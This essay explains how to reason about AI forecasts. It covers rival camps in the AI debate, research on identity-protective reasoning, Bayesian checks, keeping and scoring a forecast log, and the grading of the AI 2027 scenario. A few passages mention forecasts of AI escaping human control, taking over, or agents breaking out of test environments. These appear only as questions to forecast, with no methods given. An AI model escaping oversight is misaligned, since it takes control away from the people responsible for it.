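People who follow AI closely often belong to camps that matter to them more than a political party does. The boundaries are loose, and many people belong to two camps or none. The table covers the same points for each camp, including the conclusion a typical member would find most awkward to reach.

| Camp | Labels | Where members work and meet | Who pays | Awkward conclusion |
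|---|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about catastrophe | AI safety; "doomers" to critics | Non-profits, safety teams at AI companies, the online forum LessWrong | Donors such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Jaan Tallinn; AI companies | The danger is small |
| People who want faster development | Accelerationists, or "e/acc" | Start-ups, investment firms, the social network X | Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz | AI needs strict limits |
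| Critics of present harms | AI ethics | Universities, civil rights groups | Universities; foundations such as Ford and MacArthur | Future risks deserve more attention than present ones |
| People who doubt AI's abilities | Sceptics; "deniers" to critics | Universities, newsletters, podcasts | Universities, subscribers, book buyers | AI is about to change everything |
| Staff of leading AI companies | "The labs" | Company offices, mostly in San Francisco and London | Their employers, often partly in shares | Their own company should stop |

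Money is the easiest pressure to see. A safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being large has an incentive to conclude that it is, and an investor has an incentive to conclude that it's small. A newsletter writer who built an audience by mocking AI would lose subscribers by praising it. Camps also spend money to defeat each other. Andreessen Horowitz and others put more than $100 million into a political group that opposes strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports regulation.

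Friends and colleagues may matter more than money. In some circles in Berkeley, people who say that AI is mostly hype have to defend that view at length, and in some university departments the same happens to people who say that AI might kill everyone. Lange reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. That is an awkward thing for an employee of an AI company to say in public, but it is a common opinion among people who work on AI safety. Anyone judging how hard it was for him to say it would have to consider both groups.

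None of this shows that a camp is wrong. People often join a camp because they already share its view, so researchers at a non-profit who worry about AI may have been worried before they joined. Every camp has interests, so pointing them out only in one's opponents is also tribal updating. It is more useful to ask whether a member would have published the opposite result, as one would ask about a company's benchmark scores.

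### Kahan's experiments

The psychologist and law professor Dan Kahan spent years testing identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their group. He argued that this often makes sense for the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends.

In a 2011 study, Kahan and colleagues described fictional scientists with excellent credentials to 1,500 Americans and asked whether each was a trustworthy expert. When a scientist wrote in his book that climate change was a serious danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was an expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he wrote that the danger was small, the second group was more likely than the first to accept him as an expert.

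A later experiment tested whether people who are good with numbers do better. Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of 128 who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people miss this because they see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. In other versions the researchers swapped the headings, so that the same numbers favoured the cream. Only 41% of all participants got their problem right, and people who had scored well on a test of numeracy did better.

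Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Those whose political views fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it, by about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and about 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that highly numerate people used their skill selectively, working out the percentages when the obvious answer was unwelcome and stopping early when it was welcome. If so, learning more statistics might make people better at defending their side.

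That conclusion has not held up well. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication in 2017, but others got mixed results. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) ran the most demanding test, using a high-quality national sample and five political issues. People were again more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not. There is good evidence that politics affects how people read data, but not that better numeracy makes the problem worse.

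### Can the same pattern be reasonable?

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out in 2020 that experiments like these usually can't separate the effects of loyalty from those of prior beliefs. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already think about guns and whom they trust, as well as in which side they want to win. People who expect a result will rate a study more highly if it finds that result, and they can be right to do so.

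Suppose two people read a study which finds that a new AI system is dangerous. Beforehand, one thought there was an 80% chance that it was dangerous, and the other thought 20%. Both think the researchers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful researchers would be right 90% of the time and careless ones half the time. By Bayes' rule, the first person should now be 60% sure that the researchers are careful and the second only 34% sure, even if neither cares who wins the argument.

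Their credences in the danger itself should both rise, from 80% to 90% and from 20% to 37%. Checking whether people's credences move at all therefore seems a better test of tribal updating than asking what they think of a study. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand gave people clues of known reliability about political questions and compared their new credences with those given by Bayes' rule. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct credences, with little sign that analytic thinking made them more biased. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave people evidence on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and found that people who disliked the evidence generally still moved slightly towards it.

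The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that the views of reasonable people can diverge predictably. His example is a word puzzle such as P_A_ET. If you see that it can be "planet", you know it has a solution. If you find no word for another string of letters, you can't be sure whether it has no solution or you missed it. Dorst argues that conservation of expected evidence can fail in such cases, because people can't be certain what their evidence supports. Looking for flaws in a study is similar. Someone who searches hard for flaws in every study that alarms them about AI will find some, and someone who does the same to every reassuring study will find others. Both will learn real facts, but their views will end up further apart.

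Dorst's account explains a lot without assuming anyone is dishonest, but it doesn't explain how people choose which studies to scrutinize. If they choose based on which side a study helps, their group has influenced the result before they start reasoning. Prior beliefs also can't explain everything, since Stagnaro and colleagues still found a political effect on accuracy after accounting for them. It seems that much of what looks like tribal reasoning in other people comes from different starting points, but not all of it. An outsider usually can't tell which is which, but people can check their own reasoning.

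### Checks that have some evidence behind them

The best-known check is to imagine that the same study had come out the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in 1984 on students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students with no instructions about bias rated the study on their own side as better research and came away with stronger views. So did students who were asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge. Most people already think they are being objective, so telling them to be objective doesn't change what they do. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. Their ratings showed no significant bias, and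 their views didn't become more extreme.

A broader version is to write down reasons why one's answer might be wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that this made people's confidence match their accuracy better, while writing down reasons in favour made no difference. Two or three reasons are probably enough. In a 2002 study of hindsight by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently found it so hard that the real outcome seemed more inevitable to them.

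Paying people to be accurate also reduces the group's influence on their answers. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with political overtones, such as how unemployment had changed under a president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by 55 to 60%, and adding a smaller payment for admitting "I don't know" reduced it by about 80%. Some of the original gap therefore came from people supporting their side rather than saying what they believed, and the same may be true of the gaps in polls about AI. But Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that a substantial gap remained even with payment, so people also believe some of what suits their side. In daily life, a small bet with a friend has a similar effect. A person who calls something certain but won't risk $20 on it can see that they are probably less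 sure than they said.

Another possible sign that a group is doing the thinking is that someone's opinions on unrelated questions all match their camp's. For example, the answers to these five questions have little to do with each other: do data centres use a lot of water, could AI help someone make a biological weapon, will AI investors lose their money, do chatbots harm teenagers, and will AI raise wages? If the evidence on each were equally likely to favour either side, the chance that it favoured a particular camp on all five would be 1 in 32. Someone who agrees with their camp on all five has probably taken some of the answers on trust. That can be reasonable, because a camp that was right 90% of the time would be right about all five 59% of the time. But few camps have a record that good, so it makes sense to pick one of the opinions and look into it. Unlike the other checks, this one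 rests only on an argument, as no experiment has shown that it makes people more accurate.

### One statistic, checked from both sides

In July 2025 a group at MIT published a study that became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects fail. An essay in the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that 95% of companies that tried such projects "found little or no return on their investment".

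Suppose Priya gives 60% to the claim that AI is of little use to most businesses. If she judges the headline four times as likely if the claim is true than if it's false, she will move to 86%. Before she does, she imagines that the same study had found 95% of projects succeeding. She would have objected that it relied on a few dozen interviews and some survey answers, that the companies weren't a random sample, and that a few months is too short to judge. Those objections also apply to the study as it is.

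Next she looks for reasons why the figure might be right and her conclusion wrong. According to the essay in Understanding AI, the 95% applied only to custom tools built for businesses. Projects using general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time, and employees liked them. Even for custom tools, the 95% is doubtful. According to the study, 60% of organisations had considered them, 20% had piloted them and 5% had put them into use, so a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tools.

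Then a friend offers her an even bet that in the next similar survey, at least a fifth of companies with AI projects will report a measurable return. She wouldn't take the other side, so she doesn't really believe the 95%. She also notices that she heard the figure on the same podcast where she heard that AI companies were about to go bankrupt and that AI could never be dangerous. She decides that the study's result is about 1.3 times as likely if her claim is true as if it is false, which raises her confidence from 60% to 66%. The projects used models from early 2025, so the study is even weaker evidence about AI today.

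Her colleague Leo, an enthusiast, had dismissed the study at once because it was small. The same check applies to him. If he wants to quote the 40% success rate for general models, he has to admit it comes from the same small study.

### Why the midpoint isn't neutral

People who take the midpoint between two camps are still letting groups shape their views, because the midpoint depends on who is arguing. If one camp puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 50%, the midpoint is 26%. If the second camp's most alarmed members become its spokesmen and say 98%, the midpoint moves to 50%, though nobody has learned anything about AI. A camp can therefore pull moderate people towards it just by becoming more extreme. Giving equal weight to two advisers makes sense if they have similar records and reached their answers independently, but this is rarely true of the loudest members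 of two camps.

People in the middle also have a group, with readers who like to hear that both extremes are foolish. They can be right, but they need reasons other than being in the middle. The late-2025 essay in Understanding AI placed its author between people who expected human-level AI soon and people who thought AI was nearly useless. It argued that AI wasn't about to transform the economy because businesses would take years to reorganise around it, as factories did around electric motors. That has held up so far, as AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. The essay also said that human-level intelligence wasn't very close, which is much harder to defend after a year in which AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

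## Keeping a record and staying current

The essay in Understanding AI is published, so anyone can compare it with what happened. Most people keep their forecasts only in memory, and they often misremember them to fit the outcome. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When the students believed that something had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Someone who followed AI through 2026 could easily feel now that they had always expected the Navier–Stokes proof.

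A written log prevents this. Each entry needs a claim, resolution criteria, a credence, the main reasons for it, what would change it, and a date for rechecking it. A notebook or a spreadsheet is enough. When a credence changes, the new one goes on a new, dated line and the old one stays.

Forecasts are most useful when a decision depends on them. Sempere complains that AI forecasts rarely have this link. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress, for example, asked how many papers on language processing would appear on one website by 2030. Suppose instead that Hana, who is 19, has to choose between training as a translator and training as a nurse. Her log might contain these entries:

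| | An AI ability | Her own choice | A very large question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | METR will report a model with a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours | Junior translation jobs in her city will halve | AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
| What counts | METR's website on 30 June 2027. "Too long to measure" counts as yes. If the page is gone, the entry is void | At most 15 adverts on one job site in the first week of June 2027. She counted 30 this June | Deaths that most governments blame on AI |
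| Credence | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| Main reasons | The horizon was about 40 hours in November. It will reach about 160 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 80 if it takes seven | Two of the five agencies she rang have stopped hiring, but clients still want a person to sign legal work | Developers don't fully control their systems, but killing so many people would be hard |
| What would change it | A new METR estimate of the doubling time | News of where last year's graduates found work | A much worse attack by AI agents, or a reliable way to give AI the goals people intend |
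| Recheck by | 1 March 2027 | 15 January 2027, two weeks before applications close | 1 June 2027 |

The credences are only examples. Hana will probably never score the third entry, but writing it down still stops her estimate from changing between 1% and 30% with her mood.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose Hana had also written ten forecasts on 1 January 2026 for the end of November. She could now work out her Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability she gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

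| Forecast | Credence | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR lists an 80% time horizon of 3 hours or more | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| The best FrontierMath score passes 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $100 billion in combined annualised revenue | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| An AI system wins a Metaculus Cup | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
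| OpenAI releases a model in a GPT-6 series | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A poll finds that most Americans think AI is moving too fast | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Congress passes a law requiring licences for the most capable models | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic goes bankrupt | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The US and China sign a treaty to slow AI | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 3.02, so her score is 0.30. She would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

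To check her calibration, she can restate each credence below 50% as a credence in the opposite outcome, since a 10% chance that something will happen is a 90% chance that it won't. Counted this way, she got four of her five claims at 90% right, one of three at 80%, and neither of the two at 60% or 70%. A well-calibrated person would expect to get 8.2 of the ten right, and she got five. If the ten outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated person would get five or fewer right less than 2% of the time.

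But the outcomes weren't independent. All five of her misses are in the first five rows, which all depend on how fast AI advances. If those five events were independent, her credences would imply about a 1 in 2,000 chance of all of them happening (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). If one burst of progress could cause them all, the chance could be as high as 10%, the credence she gave the least likely of them. On the other five rows her score is 0.016. So she has good reason to raise her estimate of the speed of AI progress, but little reason to distrust her judgement about treaties or bankruptcies.

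### How little a short record proves

Even independent forecasts say little in small numbers. Suppose someone makes 20 independent claims at 80%. If they are perfectly calibrated, they should expect 16 hits, give or take about 1.8:

√(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8

If a well-calibrated person made 20 independent claims with 80% confidence, 14 hits would be unremarkable. An overconfident person whose 80% claims come true only 70% of the time would still get 16 or more hits nearly a quarter of the time. Exactly 14 hits is 1.8 times as likely for the overconfident person as for the calibrated one, so that result would raise the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 64%. It takes 64 independent claims for a ten-point gap to be twice as large as the typical variation from chance.

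Correlation makes the range much wider. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, the 1.8 grows by a factor of √(1 + 19r). With a correlation of 0.3, the person should expect 16 hits, give or take 4.6, and the 20 claims provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts suggests that errors about AI are strongly correlated, because nearly everyone he checked had expected too little. The correlation isn't perfect, though. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, expecting about half of what they went on to earn, but overestimated the top score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the best model reached 81%.

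Short, correlated records also favour people who exaggerate. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, a theoretical paper from 2023, gives the example of a contest on a single event. A forecaster who honestly reports a 50% chance can't win if others have entered 10% and 90%, because one of them will end up closer. Larger contests can have the same problem. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, warn that with 200 forecasters and ten questions, the top three may owe as much to luck as to skill. Anyone who stakes every answer on very fast AI progress will finish near the top or the bottom depending on whether it arrives, and neither result shows much about their judgement.

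One remedy is to score forecasters over several separate periods, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends for testing AI systems. Hana could score each year separately and see whether she keeps missing in the same direction. She could also choose claims that don't all depend on the speed of AI progress.

She should write a credence beside every claim, because a hit rate alone is hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Either rate would be terrible if the forecasters had thought the claims nearly certain, but excellent if they had thought them very unlikely.

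### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is one of the most detailed AI forecasts published, and two of its authors have since graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with events and calculates a pace for each, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

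The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

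The overall figure depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain in footnotes to the grading that they preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. As a hypothetical example, if those seven predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at half pace, the average of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be 60%.

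The choice also changes the projected dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. If events moved at 84% of the scenario's pace, that transition would start around May 2027, and at 58% it would start around April 2028.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that put the pace at about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of roughly 70 to 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow one, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

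Another problem was the scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up software research. The authors wrote it before METR published its trial showing that AI slowed programmers down, and they later decided that their starting figure had been too high. The speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project says that there was significant progress during the year and that the grade is therefore arguably too harsh.

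A grading like this can show which parts of a forecast held up. The discussion under the grading quotes Alexander's account of an older forecast by Cotra. In his account, the forecast was nearly right about how much companies would spend on AI and how far the price of computing would fall, but it assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Someone who had recorded only the final date would know that the forecast had failed but not which assumption to fix.

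Grading the 2025 predictions can't show that the rest of *AI 2027* will come true slightly more slowly. Its most important parts, including whether AI escapes human control, lie in the future, and the 2025 numbers barely test them. The authors also graded themselves. They published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, so others can check the calculations, but the authors chose what to measure. Naam chose a different measure and got a much worse result. At 80% success, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those in internal data from OpenAI and Google. Those data cover messier work than METR's tasks do, so both results can be right.

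By November, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow on one measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

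In their August update, three methods of forecasting when programming would be automated had given similar dates, which offered some reassurance that the model was sound. But the same people had chosen the assumptions behind all three methods, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

### Too much news

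The hardest part of keeping a log is deciding which news deserves an entry. In the two weeks after METR's assessment appeared on 5 November, many people published new forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Quickly, There's No Time*. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within a year. Most of these people were responding to the same report, so their forecasts added little to it.

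It is better to review the log on fixed dates and ignore most announcements in between. Once every three months is reasonable for a non-specialist. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months, a view is less than one doubling out of date after three months and three doublings out of date after a year. The AI Futures Project follows a similar schedule. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Work on other publications delayed even this group's second-quarter update until mid-August, so it helps to schedule reviews in a calendar.

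A few events shouldn't wait for the next review. Hana could keep a short list of triggers:

- something happens that her log gave a chance of 10% or less;
- METR changes its estimate of the doubling time by half or more;
- AI agents kill someone or cause at least $1 billion of damage;
- one of the agencies she rang stops or restarts hiring.

Each trigger is specific enough that she can tell whether it has happened. "A major breakthrough" would not work as a trigger, because companies frequently announce one. With this list, she would have gone back to her log after the Navier–Stokes proof, but not after the release of an ordinary new model.

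### Measures that run out and words that change

A benchmark can become too easy to measure progress before a forecast that depends on it can be checked. In January 2026 Cotra forecast what METR's longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. By early March the best model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 METR tasks that take people more than eight hours. With so few hard tasks left, METR could hardly distinguish a very good model from an even better one. Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could build the tasks to measure it.

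The first entry in Hana's log deals with this by counting "too long to measure" as a yes. It also helps to forecast a second measure that can't saturate, such as revenue or the number of people doing a job. If a test breaks in a way the criteria don't cover, she should mark the entry void instead of deciding afterwards what she meant.

Unclear wording causes similar trouble. AGI has many definitions, and a forecast's meaning can change even when the milestone stays the same. Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts couldn't tell whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown, although their notes implied otherwise. They then settled on dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so anyone comparing their April and August dates is comparing answers to slightly different questions.

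Hana should copy the full definition into each entry and never edit it. If she comes to prefer another definition, she can open a new entry and keep the old one open. Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions when no single definition captures the idea. This works for a personal log as long as she remembers that the answers will tend to be right or wrong together.

### Questions that take decades

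Forecasts about the largest questions get the least feedback. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after. It marks AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AGI project as open, and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s as pending. The essay could have a good record on chips and spending before anyone knows whether its main argument is right.

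A partial answer is to add nearer-term claims that the large claim depends on. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control could forecast how often AI agents will break out of test environments next year. If breakouts become rarer as agents become more capable, they should worry a little less. Sempere notes that some people with alarming views about AI don't hold any views about the next few years strongly enough to bet on them. They may still be right, but they can't earn trust through a record of forecasts, so others have to judge their views by their arguments alone.

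The record should note how much the outcome of each nearer-term claim would change confidence in the larger one. Otherwise, someone who forecasts ten small questions well can easily become more confident about a large question, even if the small ones have little bearing on it.

### Changing one's mind in public

People who have published a view risk looking foolish or disloyal when they drop it. The best evidence on this comes from politics. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) asked Americans about a president who threatened to use force abroad and then backed down. People thought worse of the president for backing down, but the drop was much smaller if the president explained that new information had changed the situation. Readers may judge writers differently from presidents, but the result suggests that explaining a change of view reduces the damage to a writer's reputation.

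Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, gave such an explanation when he changed his mind about AI forecasters. In July 2025 he published a post called *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*. In August 2026 he linked to it and quoted its claim that the leading language models "still can't compete" with the best people on social and political questions. He wrote that AI forecasters are "close now" to human performance.

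De Neufville said his old claim was probably true when he made it, and the evidence supports him. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of its best bots. His reason had been that language models seemed poor at producing new insights on their own, but he said their solutions to open mathematics problems had refuted this. He also cited the tournaments in which AI systems had since done well. He had come to think that intuitive judgement, where people have an advantage, matters less than he used to believe, because an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

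He kept the doubts that the evidence hadn't removed. He compared the tournament results to exhibition matches, and noted that AI forecasters can't read some web pages and are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning. He also disclosed that he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. This gives him a stake in his new view, so readers should check his evidence, which they can do because he named it. The one thing he left out of both posts was a numerical credence, so nobody can say how far he moved or score his accuracy.

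A log makes this kind of correction easier, because the old claim, the reasons for it and what would change it are already written down. It also helps to say in advance that the views will change. When the AI Futures Project introduced its April forecasts, it reminded readers that it had promised to revise "in both directions". Its expected dates had moved later during 2025, and the April forecasts moved them earlier.

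### Dread and fatigue

Some people stop following AI because it frightens or exhausts them. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories sometimes or often avoid the news, most commonly because it harms their mood. Alison Holman and colleagues (2014) surveyed Americans in the weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing and found that those who had taken in six or more hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. The coverage may not have caused the stress, since anxious people may watch more news, but limiting exposure has little downside.

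Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people posted about feeling physically ill after METR's assessment. He had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but he publicly backed away from that view 17 days after the assessment appeared. His main doubt was about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. He had used a sevenfold speed-up, based on informal staff polls, then calculated that if this were true, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, which he didn't believe. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and he calculated a speed-up of about 1.3 times from their answers.

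That comparison probably goes too far the other way, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI. But a reader who had waited two weeks could have weighed METR's report and the best objections to it in one evening. After alarming news, it makes sense to write down a provisional credence immediately, so that strong evidence isn't forgotten, and to look at the evidence again two weeks later before making any decision that can wait, such as leaving a job.

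The log is also useful to people who feel dread every day, because they can treat the question as closed between reviews. Reading one more thread late at night won't change their credence or make anyone safer.

### When more reading stops being worth it

Reading is worth a non-specialist's time as long as it has a reasonable chance of changing a decision. Suppose Hana thinks choosing the wrong course would cost her $20,000 in fees and lost time. If a day of reading and calling agencies has a 5% chance of revealing that her current choice is wrong, the day is worth about $1,000 to her. If the next day has only a 0.2% chance, it is worth $40, and she would do better to spend it at work.

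She can't know those chances exactly, but her log can help her estimate them. If she notes her credences before and after each reading session, she will see how much her reading usually changes them. When ten sessions in a row have moved no credence by more than a couple of points and changed none of her plans, she can safely cut back. She should also consider what she read, since ten opinion columns may have changed little because they all discussed the same report. An hour reading the original report, or talking to someone who does the job she is considering, could still be worth more than all ten.

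Nobody seems to have measured how much reading an ordinary citizen needs to hold a sensible view of AI. A couple of hours every three months, plus an hour after a trigger, is probably enough to vote or talk about AI sensibly. People who manage other people's money, plan a school's courses or advise a government need more, because their mistakes do more harm. Anyone who enjoys the subject can read as much as they like, provided they don't revise their credences every time they read something.
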